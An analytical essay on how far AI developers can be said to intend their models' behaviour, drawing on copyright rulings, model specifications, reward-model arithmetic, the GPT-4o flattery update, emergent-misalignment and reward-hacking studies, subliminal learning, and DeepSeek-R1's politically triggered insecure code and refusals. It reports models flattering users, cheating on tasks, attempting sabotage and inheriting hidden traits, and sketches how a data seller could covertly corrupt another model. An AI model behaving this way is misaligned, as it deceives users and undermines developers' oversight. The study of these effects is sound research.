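GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in Germany, complaining that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics by nine well-known German authors largely word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a further claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

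According to an editor's headnote to LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing the original lyrics with a model's answer to a simple prompt can be enough to prove that the model memorised them. This is sensible for lyrics, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce most of a song by coincidence, but the inference would be much weaker for a common phrase.

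The court then held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the output. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons. The companies ran the models, had selected the lyrics as training data, and were responsible for the models' design and for the memorisation. The users had typed only simple prompts, so the specific words came from the model. By this reasoning, a user who worked hard to extract the lyrics might bear more of the responsibility, but the case did not involve such a user.

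The judgment establishes something close to a causal path from the developer's choices about data and design to ChatGPT's output, but it does not establish content match. German copyright law requires no fault for an injunction and only negligence for damages, so GEMA did not have to prove that anyone wanted ChatGPT to recite songs. The word "selected" is also ambiguous, because a company can select lyrics by choosing particular songs or by accepting a huge collection of web pages that happens to contain them. Either would support the court's conclusion about responsibility, but only the first would suggest that somebody had these songs in mind.

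The ruling is not final. Förster (2026) listed an appeal as pending in April 2026, and according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* the case is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026 the lower court also ruled against the AI music company Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that Suno had taken songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. Circumventing restrictions is hard to do by accident, so Suno presumably meant to acquire the songs, but this doesn't establish whether it also meant its model to reproduce them.

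### One filtering decision

Suppose a developer filters out web pages that mention many drug names, to avoid spam from online pharmacies. The filter also blocks a large health forum. The data team asks for an exemption, and the head of pretraining approves it. Many posts on the forum urge people to stop taking prescribed medicines, and the finished model sometimes gives users the same advice.

Identification is easy to apply here because one senior person approved the exemption on a known date. She had read a short summary containing the forum's size and a prediction that including it would improve answers to health questions. She therefore intended to include the forum, but not to produce a model that gives this advice. If she had read some of the posts and written that she wanted a model with less respect for doctors, there would be a content match. Training two small models, one with the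 forum and one without, could then help show whether her decision caused the advice. But nobody can read billions of documents before approving them, so people in her position will usually have intentions about sources and categories of text, and seldom about particular behaviours.

For aggregation, the relevant facts might be spread across three employees: a labeller who had read some of the posts while rating the quality of web pages, an engineer who knew how much of the training data came from the forum, and a researcher who knew that even 1 per cent of the text can change a model's conduct. Together they would know enough to see a risk, but not enough to be virtually certain of the result, because it would also depend on fine-tuning. Combining their knowledge therefore doesn't produce an intention. The company might still be at fault for failing to check. If it had a search index like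 OLMoTrace, staff could have found the posts in seconds, and the company would score highly on Perrier's measure of corporate knowledge for knowing that the posts were there.

If an outsider had written the posts to corrupt the model and no employee had noticed them, the employees would have no partial knowledge to combine. A search index wouldn't help much either, since they wouldn't know which phrase to look for.

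The organisational culture approach looks at the exemption alongside the company's standing data policy. If the company routinely exempts any source that improves test scores, without reading a sample, that practice shows what it cares about and what risks it will accept. But neither that practice nor a gap in the written policy shows that the company wanted bad medical advice. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and says that future filtering will detect individual harms in a more tailored way. A reader can infer that its developer wanted to limit memorisation and protect privacy, but not that it wanted the harms it had yet to filter for.

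A standing policy is much better evidence of a company's intention when it names the behaviour it is meant to prevent or produce. If a company adopts a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* and records that the filter is meant to keep models ignorant of dangerous biology, the resulting ignorance expresses the company's intention, no matter who approved the filter. The code would also show whether the company applied the policy, but outsiders can rarely check this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged whether it worked.

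## Fine-tuning: behaviour shaped by instructions, raters and rewards

Developers seldom write down what they want a model to learn from a web archive, but several publish long descriptions of how the finished model should behave. These model specifications are the clearest written evidence of what a developer intended, and its staff try to put them into effect during fine-tuning.

### What developers write down

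OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the "intended behavior" of the company's models and ranks the instructions they receive. Nobody can override its root-level rules, which mostly forbid serious harms. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of deployers who build products on its models, those of users, and finally guidelines that context can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

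The rule against flattery is a user-level default that only an explicit instruction can override. A model that gives a poet nothing but praise is consistent with OpenAI's written intentions if the poet asked for only praise, but not if the poet asked for a critique.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions" for Claude, the company's family of models. They treat it as the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and aim to keep all of Claude's other training consistent with it. The listed authors are five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Unless the models have intentions of their own, the models' contributions show what Anthropic intended only because people at Anthropic adopted them.

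Identification works poorly for documents like these. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have written parts of the text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the result. OpenAI concedes that nobody can hold all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. An investigator might find one approver who had read and agreed with the sentence about flattery, but has little need to. Peter French's account of corporate intention fits better, because the company adopted the text by its own procedure and uses it as policy.

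The text also changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The September revision added a section that forbids the assistant to pursue goals of its own, such as revenue for OpenAI. Because that section came later, it is not evidence of what the company intended when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

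A later version of the Model Spec can match a model's behaviour because OpenAI revised the Spec to fit it. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model or the Spec. A change to the Spec shows that the company decided to keep the behaviour, but the new text did not produce it. An investigator who wants to know why the model first behaved that way needs the version in force during training.

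### How far models follow the documents

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement in a specification, and language models judged whether the answers complied. With each developer's own model as judge, Anthropic's models complied with their developer's specification 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Google's low score means less than the others because its specification was a set of rules from 2022 for an earlier system, Sparrow.

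OpenAI's own researchers found a similar level of compliance for its older models and a higher level for newer ones. Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts with the help of AI models for *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts describe simple everyday situations and don't reflect how often each situation occurs.

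Models do worse on harder tests, such as those in *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), which put each rule to the models in four ways, from a plain request to adversarial pressure. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests, while Claude Haiku broke Anthropic's in none of 88 and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87. A Claude model judged the responses, but Google and OpenAI models that re-scored part of the sample also found GPT-4o far worse. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the version tested was 16 months older than the specification. On a smaller set of tests, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 32 per cent of the hard constraints, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4o. Rhodes and Singer also found that passages tended to lose their qualifications when turned into short rules, which makes models look less compliant than they are.

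A model's compliance with a specification is evidence that its behaviour matches the document, but little evidence that the document caused the behaviour. If a specification produces a model's good conduct, that model should follow it better than rival models do. Rhodes and Singer tested this with two developers' specifications, using three models from Google and Meta to estimate how much easier one was to follow than the other. After correcting for that difference, Haiku scored 3.8 percentage points better on its own developer's document, Sonnet 2.5 points better and GPT-4o 2.7 points worse. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

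This doesn't prove that the documents have no effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic want broadly similar things from their models, and a model trained to satisfy one document will satisfy much of the other. A rule that only one developer has written is better evidence. OpenAI wanted refusals to be about a sentence long and never preachy, and Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT models mostly complied while other developers' models did badly. Claude models, which did better on OpenAI's document overall, often refused at length and in a tone that could seem judgmental. When an unusual rule is followed only by models from the company that wrote it, the rule or the aim behind it probably influenced their behaviour.

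Even a written rule can misstate what its authors wanted. OpenAI told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer disclaimers and give only generic advice. In the same study, judges marked models as non-compliant because they explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it. The models departed from the rule's wording but probably did what OpenAI would have wanted, so a low score does not always mean that content match fails.

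Rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that forced models to trade one principle against another, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the model specification. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people who rank a model's outputs and the algorithms that learn from their rankings must then use considerable discretion. The public can read the specification but seldom learns how raters and algorithms use that discretion. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how well they succeed.

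### What a hundred raters add up to

Raters often compare two answers at a time, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. Suppose a user has written a weak business plan. Answer A criticises it bluntly, answer B softens the criticism with praise, and answer C only praises it. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

One way to combine these rankings is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third.

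| Answer | Points from 60 raters | Points from 40 raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt criticism | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B: softened criticism | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C: praise only | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The resulting ranking is B, then A, then C. No rater holds this ranking, and 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that the standard way of training a reward model can produce the same ranking as a Borda count. The reward model gives each answer x a score r(x), and predicts how often a rater will prefer x to y from the difference between their scores:

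P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins, added up over all its opponents, equals its actual share:

Σ P(x over y) = Σ w(x, y), summing over every other answer y

Here w(x, y) is the fraction of raters who prefer x to y. The right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. These are the Borda totals divided by 100. Since a higher score raises an answer's predicted wins against every opponent, the answers with larger totals must get higher scores. The fitted model predicts that about 58 per cent of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do.

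The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that there is plenty of data, and that the reward model can give each answer whatever score fits best. It also assumes that the reward model is trained without information about which rater made which choice. A developer that recorded this could see that its raters fell into two groups with different tastes. Real reward models have to estimate scores for answers nobody has rated, so their scores match the Borda count only roughly.

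The choice of pairs can change the winner. If the developer never showed B alongside C, A would win 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of them, and the reward model would rank A first, with B and C tied. B's advantage comes from the raters' unanimous preference for it over C, which is pure praise.

The raters' preferences therefore played a role similar to that of the novels and forum posts used in pretraining. They helped to produce the ranking, but no rater intended it. If anyone did, it is more likely to have been the engineers, who chose the pairs and the method. An engineer directly intends the model to be gentle if they work through the arithmetic and keep the method because it favours gentle answers, but not if they use a standard method without thinking about disagreement between raters.

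Raters may also be following instructions. If the guidelines told all 100 to rank softened criticism first, the model's preference for it would express the intention of whoever wrote the guidelines. A developer can also replace human raters with a model. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement, Claude itself uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses. The written policy then shapes the model more directly, although its effect still depends on how an earlier Claude model interprets the text.

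### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users. In the first, it said it had wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective" but had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it described a wider set of causes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before combining them in one model, so it can examine their combined effect only at the end.

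In its second account, OpenAI also described what it knew before the launch. Its standard tests generally looked good, as did a small trial with users (an A/B test). The expert testers did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It wrote, "In the end, we decided to launch", without saying who "we" were, and later called this the wrong decision.

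Identification requires a named person, and there is none in the published record. Even if there were, that person might not have intended the model to flatter. Good scores, satisfied users and some uneasy colleagues would not have made flattery virtually certain to whoever approved the release. Whoever added the ratings had a sensible reason, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

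The main question is what these people knew about the ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but did not say when it learned this. If the person who set the weights already knew, and knew that the new signal would weaken the signal that kept flattery in check, she was at least reckless. If she learned it from the investigation, she may only have been careless. Settling the question would take evidence such as internal messages, rather than the company's own account, which it wrote within days of an embarrassing failure.

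Combining what different people at the company knew makes it look better informed. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as mirroring, in which a model echoes its user, and emotional reliance. None of that research had yet become part of the release process. This knowledge and the testers' unease would together support a finding that the company knew flattery was a real risk and knew it wasn't measuring it. That strengthens the case that the company was reckless, but not that it intended the model to flatter users.

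The organisational culture approach reveals more, because it considers which test results could stop a launch. Before this update, those tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress, and it did not formally require anyone to approve a model's personality. When testers' impressions conflicted with users' approval, OpenAI went with users' approval. A court could fairly infer that OpenAI intended to release models that users like and was willing to take risks over why they like them. Nothing in the process shows that OpenAI chose flattery as the means.

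OpenAI's response supports this reading. The company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, to add tests for flattery, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would publish the known limitations of each update. In its first account, it said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, so this change may reduce the pressure towards flattery without removing it.

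These changes also affect how an investigator should judge any later release. If another model flattered users as badly, either it would have passed a test designed to catch this or somebody would have released it despite the test result. Releasing it despite the result would resemble what Captain Cook College did when it removed safeguards after learning what they prevented.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

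In the GPT-4o case, the unwanted behaviour was closely related to what the training rewarded. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not told about.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers called for AI to enslave humans, praised tyrants or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned in this way. On a larger set they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions.

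The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. A model fine-tuned on these examples wrote insecure code but showed almost none of the broader misconduct, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that answers that secretly harm a user, unlike answers that help a teacher, are typical of a malicious character, and training on them makes the model imitate such a character in general.

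Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and in some models up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a version that arose when a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The model then also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct. This fits the teaching comparison well and suggests that an example's apparent purpose can matter as much as its content.

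Someone who maliciously trains a model on insecure code intends the insecure code, but his intention covers what the model then says about enslaving humans only if he wanted a generally harmful model and used code as a convenient way to get one. If he secretly wanted a coding assistant to harm its users, dangerous advice also fits that aim, described broadly enough, because it harms them too. But he wanted a particular kind of harm by a particular means, and hostile remarks about humanity might ruin his plan by alerting people that something was wrong.

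The case is weaker still for a trainer who means no harm. An engineer might collect flawed code from student projects because she needs more examples, and not notice that the answers leave out any warning. If her model turns hostile, her choice clearly caused its behaviour, and a controlled comparison could prove it. But the behaviour matches nothing she intended, because she did not intend the model to produce even the insecure code.

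The answer depends on what people know about fine-tuning. Before they published, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real ones highly surprising. A developer that produced the effect by accident before 2025 could hardly have been virtually certain of it. A developer that uses the same recipe today and knows the published rates still cannot predict which answers will be hostile, but even at a rate of 6 per cent, the chance that a hundred such questions would all get acceptable answers is only about 0.2 per cent. If it releases the model to thousands of people for some other purpose, it obliquely intends some of them to get hostile answers.

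Nobody intended the first model's hostility, but researchers who repeat the experiment want the misconduct in order to study it. Their model's hostility therefore expresses a direct intention, even though its training was nearly identical.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless example of this kind of spread in unusual detail. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins became noticeable with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After that launch, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI began a serious investigation only after GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more.

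At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option was "Nerdy". Its system prompt called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, they had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other ChatGPT responses.

To find out why, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare outputs the model had produced for the same task during training. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

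Reused data probably helped the habit to spread. Developers often reuse a model's responses from reinforcement learning as examples in later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI does not call this proof, and it does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward. But the concentration of goblins in one personality, the bias in that personality's reward and the creatures in the later training data all support the same explanation. The causal path is very well documented for a behaviour of a commercial model.

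Whether a goblin matches what the designers of the Nerdy reward intended depends on where it appears. They wanted playful language, and a goblin metaphor in a Nerdy response is playful, so it expresses their intention under that broad description, even though nobody had chosen goblins. OpenAI says that it gave high rewards to creature metaphors "unknowingly". A goblin in an ordinary response doesn't match their intention, because they had limited the reward to the Nerdy style, which users had to choose.

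Identifying the person who designed the reward therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Aggregation adds little to the explanation for GPT-5.1, since no one seems to have known yet that the reward favoured mentions of creatures. The organisational culture approach draws attention to the practice of reusing a model's outputs as training examples, which carried the habit from one model to the next. That practice shows that OpenAI was willing to pass on a model's style without checking every word of the outputs, but not that it wanted the models to mention goblins.

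OpenAI's position changed once it understood the cause. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI released it with an added instruction to suppress these mentions. Anyone at the company who was virtually certain that some would still occur obliquely intended them, in the strict legal sense, while trying to stop them, which is a good reason not to treat oblique intention as a sign of what a developer wants.

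OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the mentions of goblins back. A user who runs it is the only person involved who clearly and directly intends the model to talk about goblins.

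## Third-party components: behaviour that arrives from another company

OpenAI could trace why its models mentioned goblins because it had built the rewards and training data itself. Many companies that sell AI products have built only part of what they sell. A travel firm's chatbot might start as one company's base model, which a second company fine-tuned on examples it bought from a third. The third company may have produced those examples with somebody else's model. The chatbot may also use tools, such as a search engine, and repeat any errors in their results.

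Many American companies now build on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated this practice for seven months (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told them it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it thought replacing one could take six months.

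The chairmen warn that a company adopting a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". This is true, since Alibaba's choices of data and rewards still affect what Airbnb's assistant does. But influence meets only the causal half of the test for expressing an intention. The chairmen also argue that China promotes open-weight models to make other countries depend on them. That would be an intention about who uses the models, and it wouldn't show whether anyone wanted Airbnb's assistant to give a guest a particular answer.

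*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports recommendations that include an AI bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. An investigator could use this list to see which companies to ask about a behaviour. Without it, those companies can be hard to identify, because people adapt and rename models before passing them on.

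### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a careful buyer can acquire a behaviour that leaves no visible sign in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and threw away every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls, on the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

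The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this, which is easiest to see when the teacher gets its trait from a little extra training. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + d, where d is small. On any input, the difference d changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is:

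s = η Jᵀ J d

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by the direction of the teacher:

dᵀ s = η |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject, including numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. This argument can't be used to predict how strongly any one trait, such as liking owls, will transfer, because a student can move closer to the teacher overall without picking up that trait.

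Later experiments showed that a shared base model helps greatly but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models all trained on the same text. Some teacher-student pairs also shared their random starting weights, the order in which they saw the text, or both. They trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and controls on numbers from teachers without that preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and by how much in those cases.

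| What the teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Order of the text only | 16% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

The student's developer also affects the result by choosing the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when the researchers adjusted all their weights, and 87 per cent of the time when the researchers left those weights unchanged and trained only the smallest possible adapter, a cheap add-on that many developers use for fine-tuning.

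The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, gave a Qwen model a preference for wolves in this way. The wolf appeared in up to 50 per cent of the model's answers when testing used the same system prompt as training, but in about 13 per cent when testing omitted it, not far above the original model's 9 per cent. Their conclusion that the effect was a fragile by-product of adapters now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced it while training all of a model's weights, and Feng and colleagues found that doing so mainly requires far more data.

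Suppose a toy company instructs a model to love owls, uses it to write number puzzles and sells the puzzles. A bank fine-tunes its own copy of the same base model on them, and its assistant begins telling customers about owls. The assistant's love of owls expresses nobody's intention, although all three companies contributed to it. The toy company did intend a model to love owls, and that intention led to the bank's problem, but it wanted this for a toy. It is like Davidson's man, who flipped a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerted a burglar. The bank chose the data and the training method, but it wanted a model that was good with numbers. The maker of the base model gave both companies their starting point without knowing about either project.

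The toy company would obliquely intend the result only if it was virtually certain that the bank's model would pick up the trait. To be that certain, it would need to know which base model the bank used, how the bank trained it and what system prompt the bank added. Data sellers rarely know all this, and the difference between 3 and 87 per cent shows how much these details matter.

A seller who wants to corrupt the bank's model is in the same position as someone who plants web text for developers to collect. If the plan works, the behaviour expresses the seller's intention. Ordinary text would probably serve such a seller better than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday requests and filters remove any answer that mentions the thing the teacher favours. The preference can still pass to a different base model, probably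 because the answers keep subtle traces of it. But the seller may not get exactly the intended result. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's, so a teacher that prefers emerald might produce a student that prefers a similar colour.

Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, can pass habits from one company's model to another's. The House chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. If a Chinese model picked up an American model's habits this way and Airbnb then adopted it, Airbnb would be using a model with habits that neither Airbnb nor the Chinese developer chose. The American developer may have wanted those habits in its own model, but it took no part in building the Chinese one.

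### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Buyers of a finished model face a similar uncertainty about what its maker wanted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm wrote 50 programming tasks and told the model whom the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or a hospital run by Uyghurs. None of the 121 descriptions it tried was relevant to how the code should be written. It ran every combination of task and description five times, making 30,250 requests, and used another AI model to score the answers for security. In a sample of 85 answers, that model's classification of the code as vulnerable or not matched a human expert's 91 per cent of the time.

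R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no description, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because each description produced only 250 answers, so the increase is about 20 extra insecure programs. With 121 descriptions, one or two might show a large increase by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) all made the code significantly less secure.

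CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, but said it lacked the information to establish the cause. It suggested that DeepSeek might have trained the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model could then have come to associate certain groups with something bad and behaved badly when it saw their names. This would resemble the experiments by Betley and colleagues, in which training models on insecure code led them to make hostile remarks. The news site VentureBeat described the same findings as DeepSeek "weaponizing" regulatory compliance, which implies a purpose that CrowdStrike had not found.

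Deliberate sabotage could also have produced this pattern, though it would have been rather ineffective, since nearly three-quarters of the programs for Tibet had no such flaw. Only DeepSeek's records could settle whether the flaws were deliberate. They would express its engineers' intention if the engineers had rewarded insecure code in response to requests that mentioned Tibet, but would be a side effect if the engineers had rewarded only political conformity.

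R1's refusals are easier to attribute. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights. A developer that trains a model to avoid politically sensitive subjects intends refusals of roughly this kind, even if nobody had programming requests in mind. If China's rules prompted the training, the refusals may also express what the regulators wanted.

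CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A buyer can see from the name "Llama" that Meta made the base model, but the bias probably came from R1. Because R1 was not built on Llama, the bias more likely passed through the visible content of the answers than through the kind of hidden signal that Cloud and colleagues found in model-generated numbers.

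### The limits of looking inside one company

Identification requires a senior person whose mind counts as the company's. Suppose an American software firm uses DeepSeek's R1, and its product writes insecure code for a Tibetan charity. Even if DeepSeek's head of training intended this, her intention would not count as the American firm's, because she manages nothing there. The firm's technology chief chose R1, but perhaps only because it was cheap and wrote good code. A court could examine both people's intentions and still find nobody at the American firm who intended the flaws.

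The *Bank of New England* instruction covered only the knowledge of the bank's own employees, so it gives no reason to add what DeepSeek's engineers knew about R1's training to what the American firm's staff knew about their customers. In *Kojic*, the judges would not combine the knowledge of two managers at the same bank, because neither had a duty to tell the other anything. Two companies may also have no duty to share what they know, and may have commercial reasons to keep it secret. A contract that required the supplier to report known faults would strengthen the case for treating the buyer as informed, but someone who downloads an open-weight model often has no such contract.

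Sometimes the companies together know little about a component's faults because each assumes that another has checked for them. In 2023 David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought this was beyond their power, ability or responsibility, and left it to people earlier or later in the supply chain. The interviews cannot show how common this attitude was, and companies have since gained much more experience with large language models. But they do show how competent people throughout a supply chain can fail to look for a fault. Such a failure is evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of a badly designed industry, but not that anyone intended the fault.

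### When several companies act as one system

The organisational culture approach can extend more easily beyond a single company. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant argues that several companies can operate as one coordinated system of conduct, and that such a system usually shows the parent company's state of mind. She returns to her example of the cook. The cook still intends to make a cake when a carer from an outside agency beats the eggs, even if the carer is daydreaming or mistakenly believes that following the recipe will ruin the cake.

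Bant finds support in cases about Australian colleges that recruited students through outside agents. One college, Empower, used marketing firms that hired dozens of subcontractors. The regulator did not allege that any officer of Empower knew of a specific instance of misconduct, and the recruiters had no scripts. But Empower's target market included disadvantaged communities, and it helped to pay for the "free" laptops that attracted students. It also paid the recruiters commission and gave them practically no training. Justice Gleeson held that the system was unconscionable and reflected "callous indifference" to consumer protection. Bant thinks this indifference was probably a form of recklessness, so the case is better evidence that a network can show a culpable state of mind than that it can show an intention.

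Another company's work belongs to the system when the main company has enough control for the role the other company plays and actually exercises that control. Owning shares is not enough. In *CSR v Wren*, a court held a parent company responsible for conditions in a subsidiary's factory, where the manager was one of the parent's own employees. In *James Hardie v Hall*, an appeal court refused to do the same for a company that owned about 95 per cent of a subsidiary and often influenced its board. Bant thinks the court in *Hall* paid too much attention to who formally employed the injured worker and should have asked whose system of work had exposed him to asbestos. Both cases concerned a duty of care, so neither court had to find that anyone intended the harm.

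This reasoning applies to an AI developer that hires an outside firm to rate answers. The developer writes the guidelines, checks samples of the work and replaces raters who don't follow instructions. If the guidelines tell raters to reward flattery, the developer can't disown the result by pointing out that another company employed the raters. The same could apply to a subsidiary that trains models to its parent's plan.

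An open-weight supplier with no continuing control over its model does not run the systems that other companies build with it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. As far as this evidence shows, Alibaba does not choose what Airbnb's assistant is for, write its instructions or check its answers. Airbnb is not acting on Alibaba's behalf, so its assistant is not part of a system that Alibaba runs. According to the House chairmen, some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These would give suppliers more influence, but setting a model's price would not alone let them control what users do with it.

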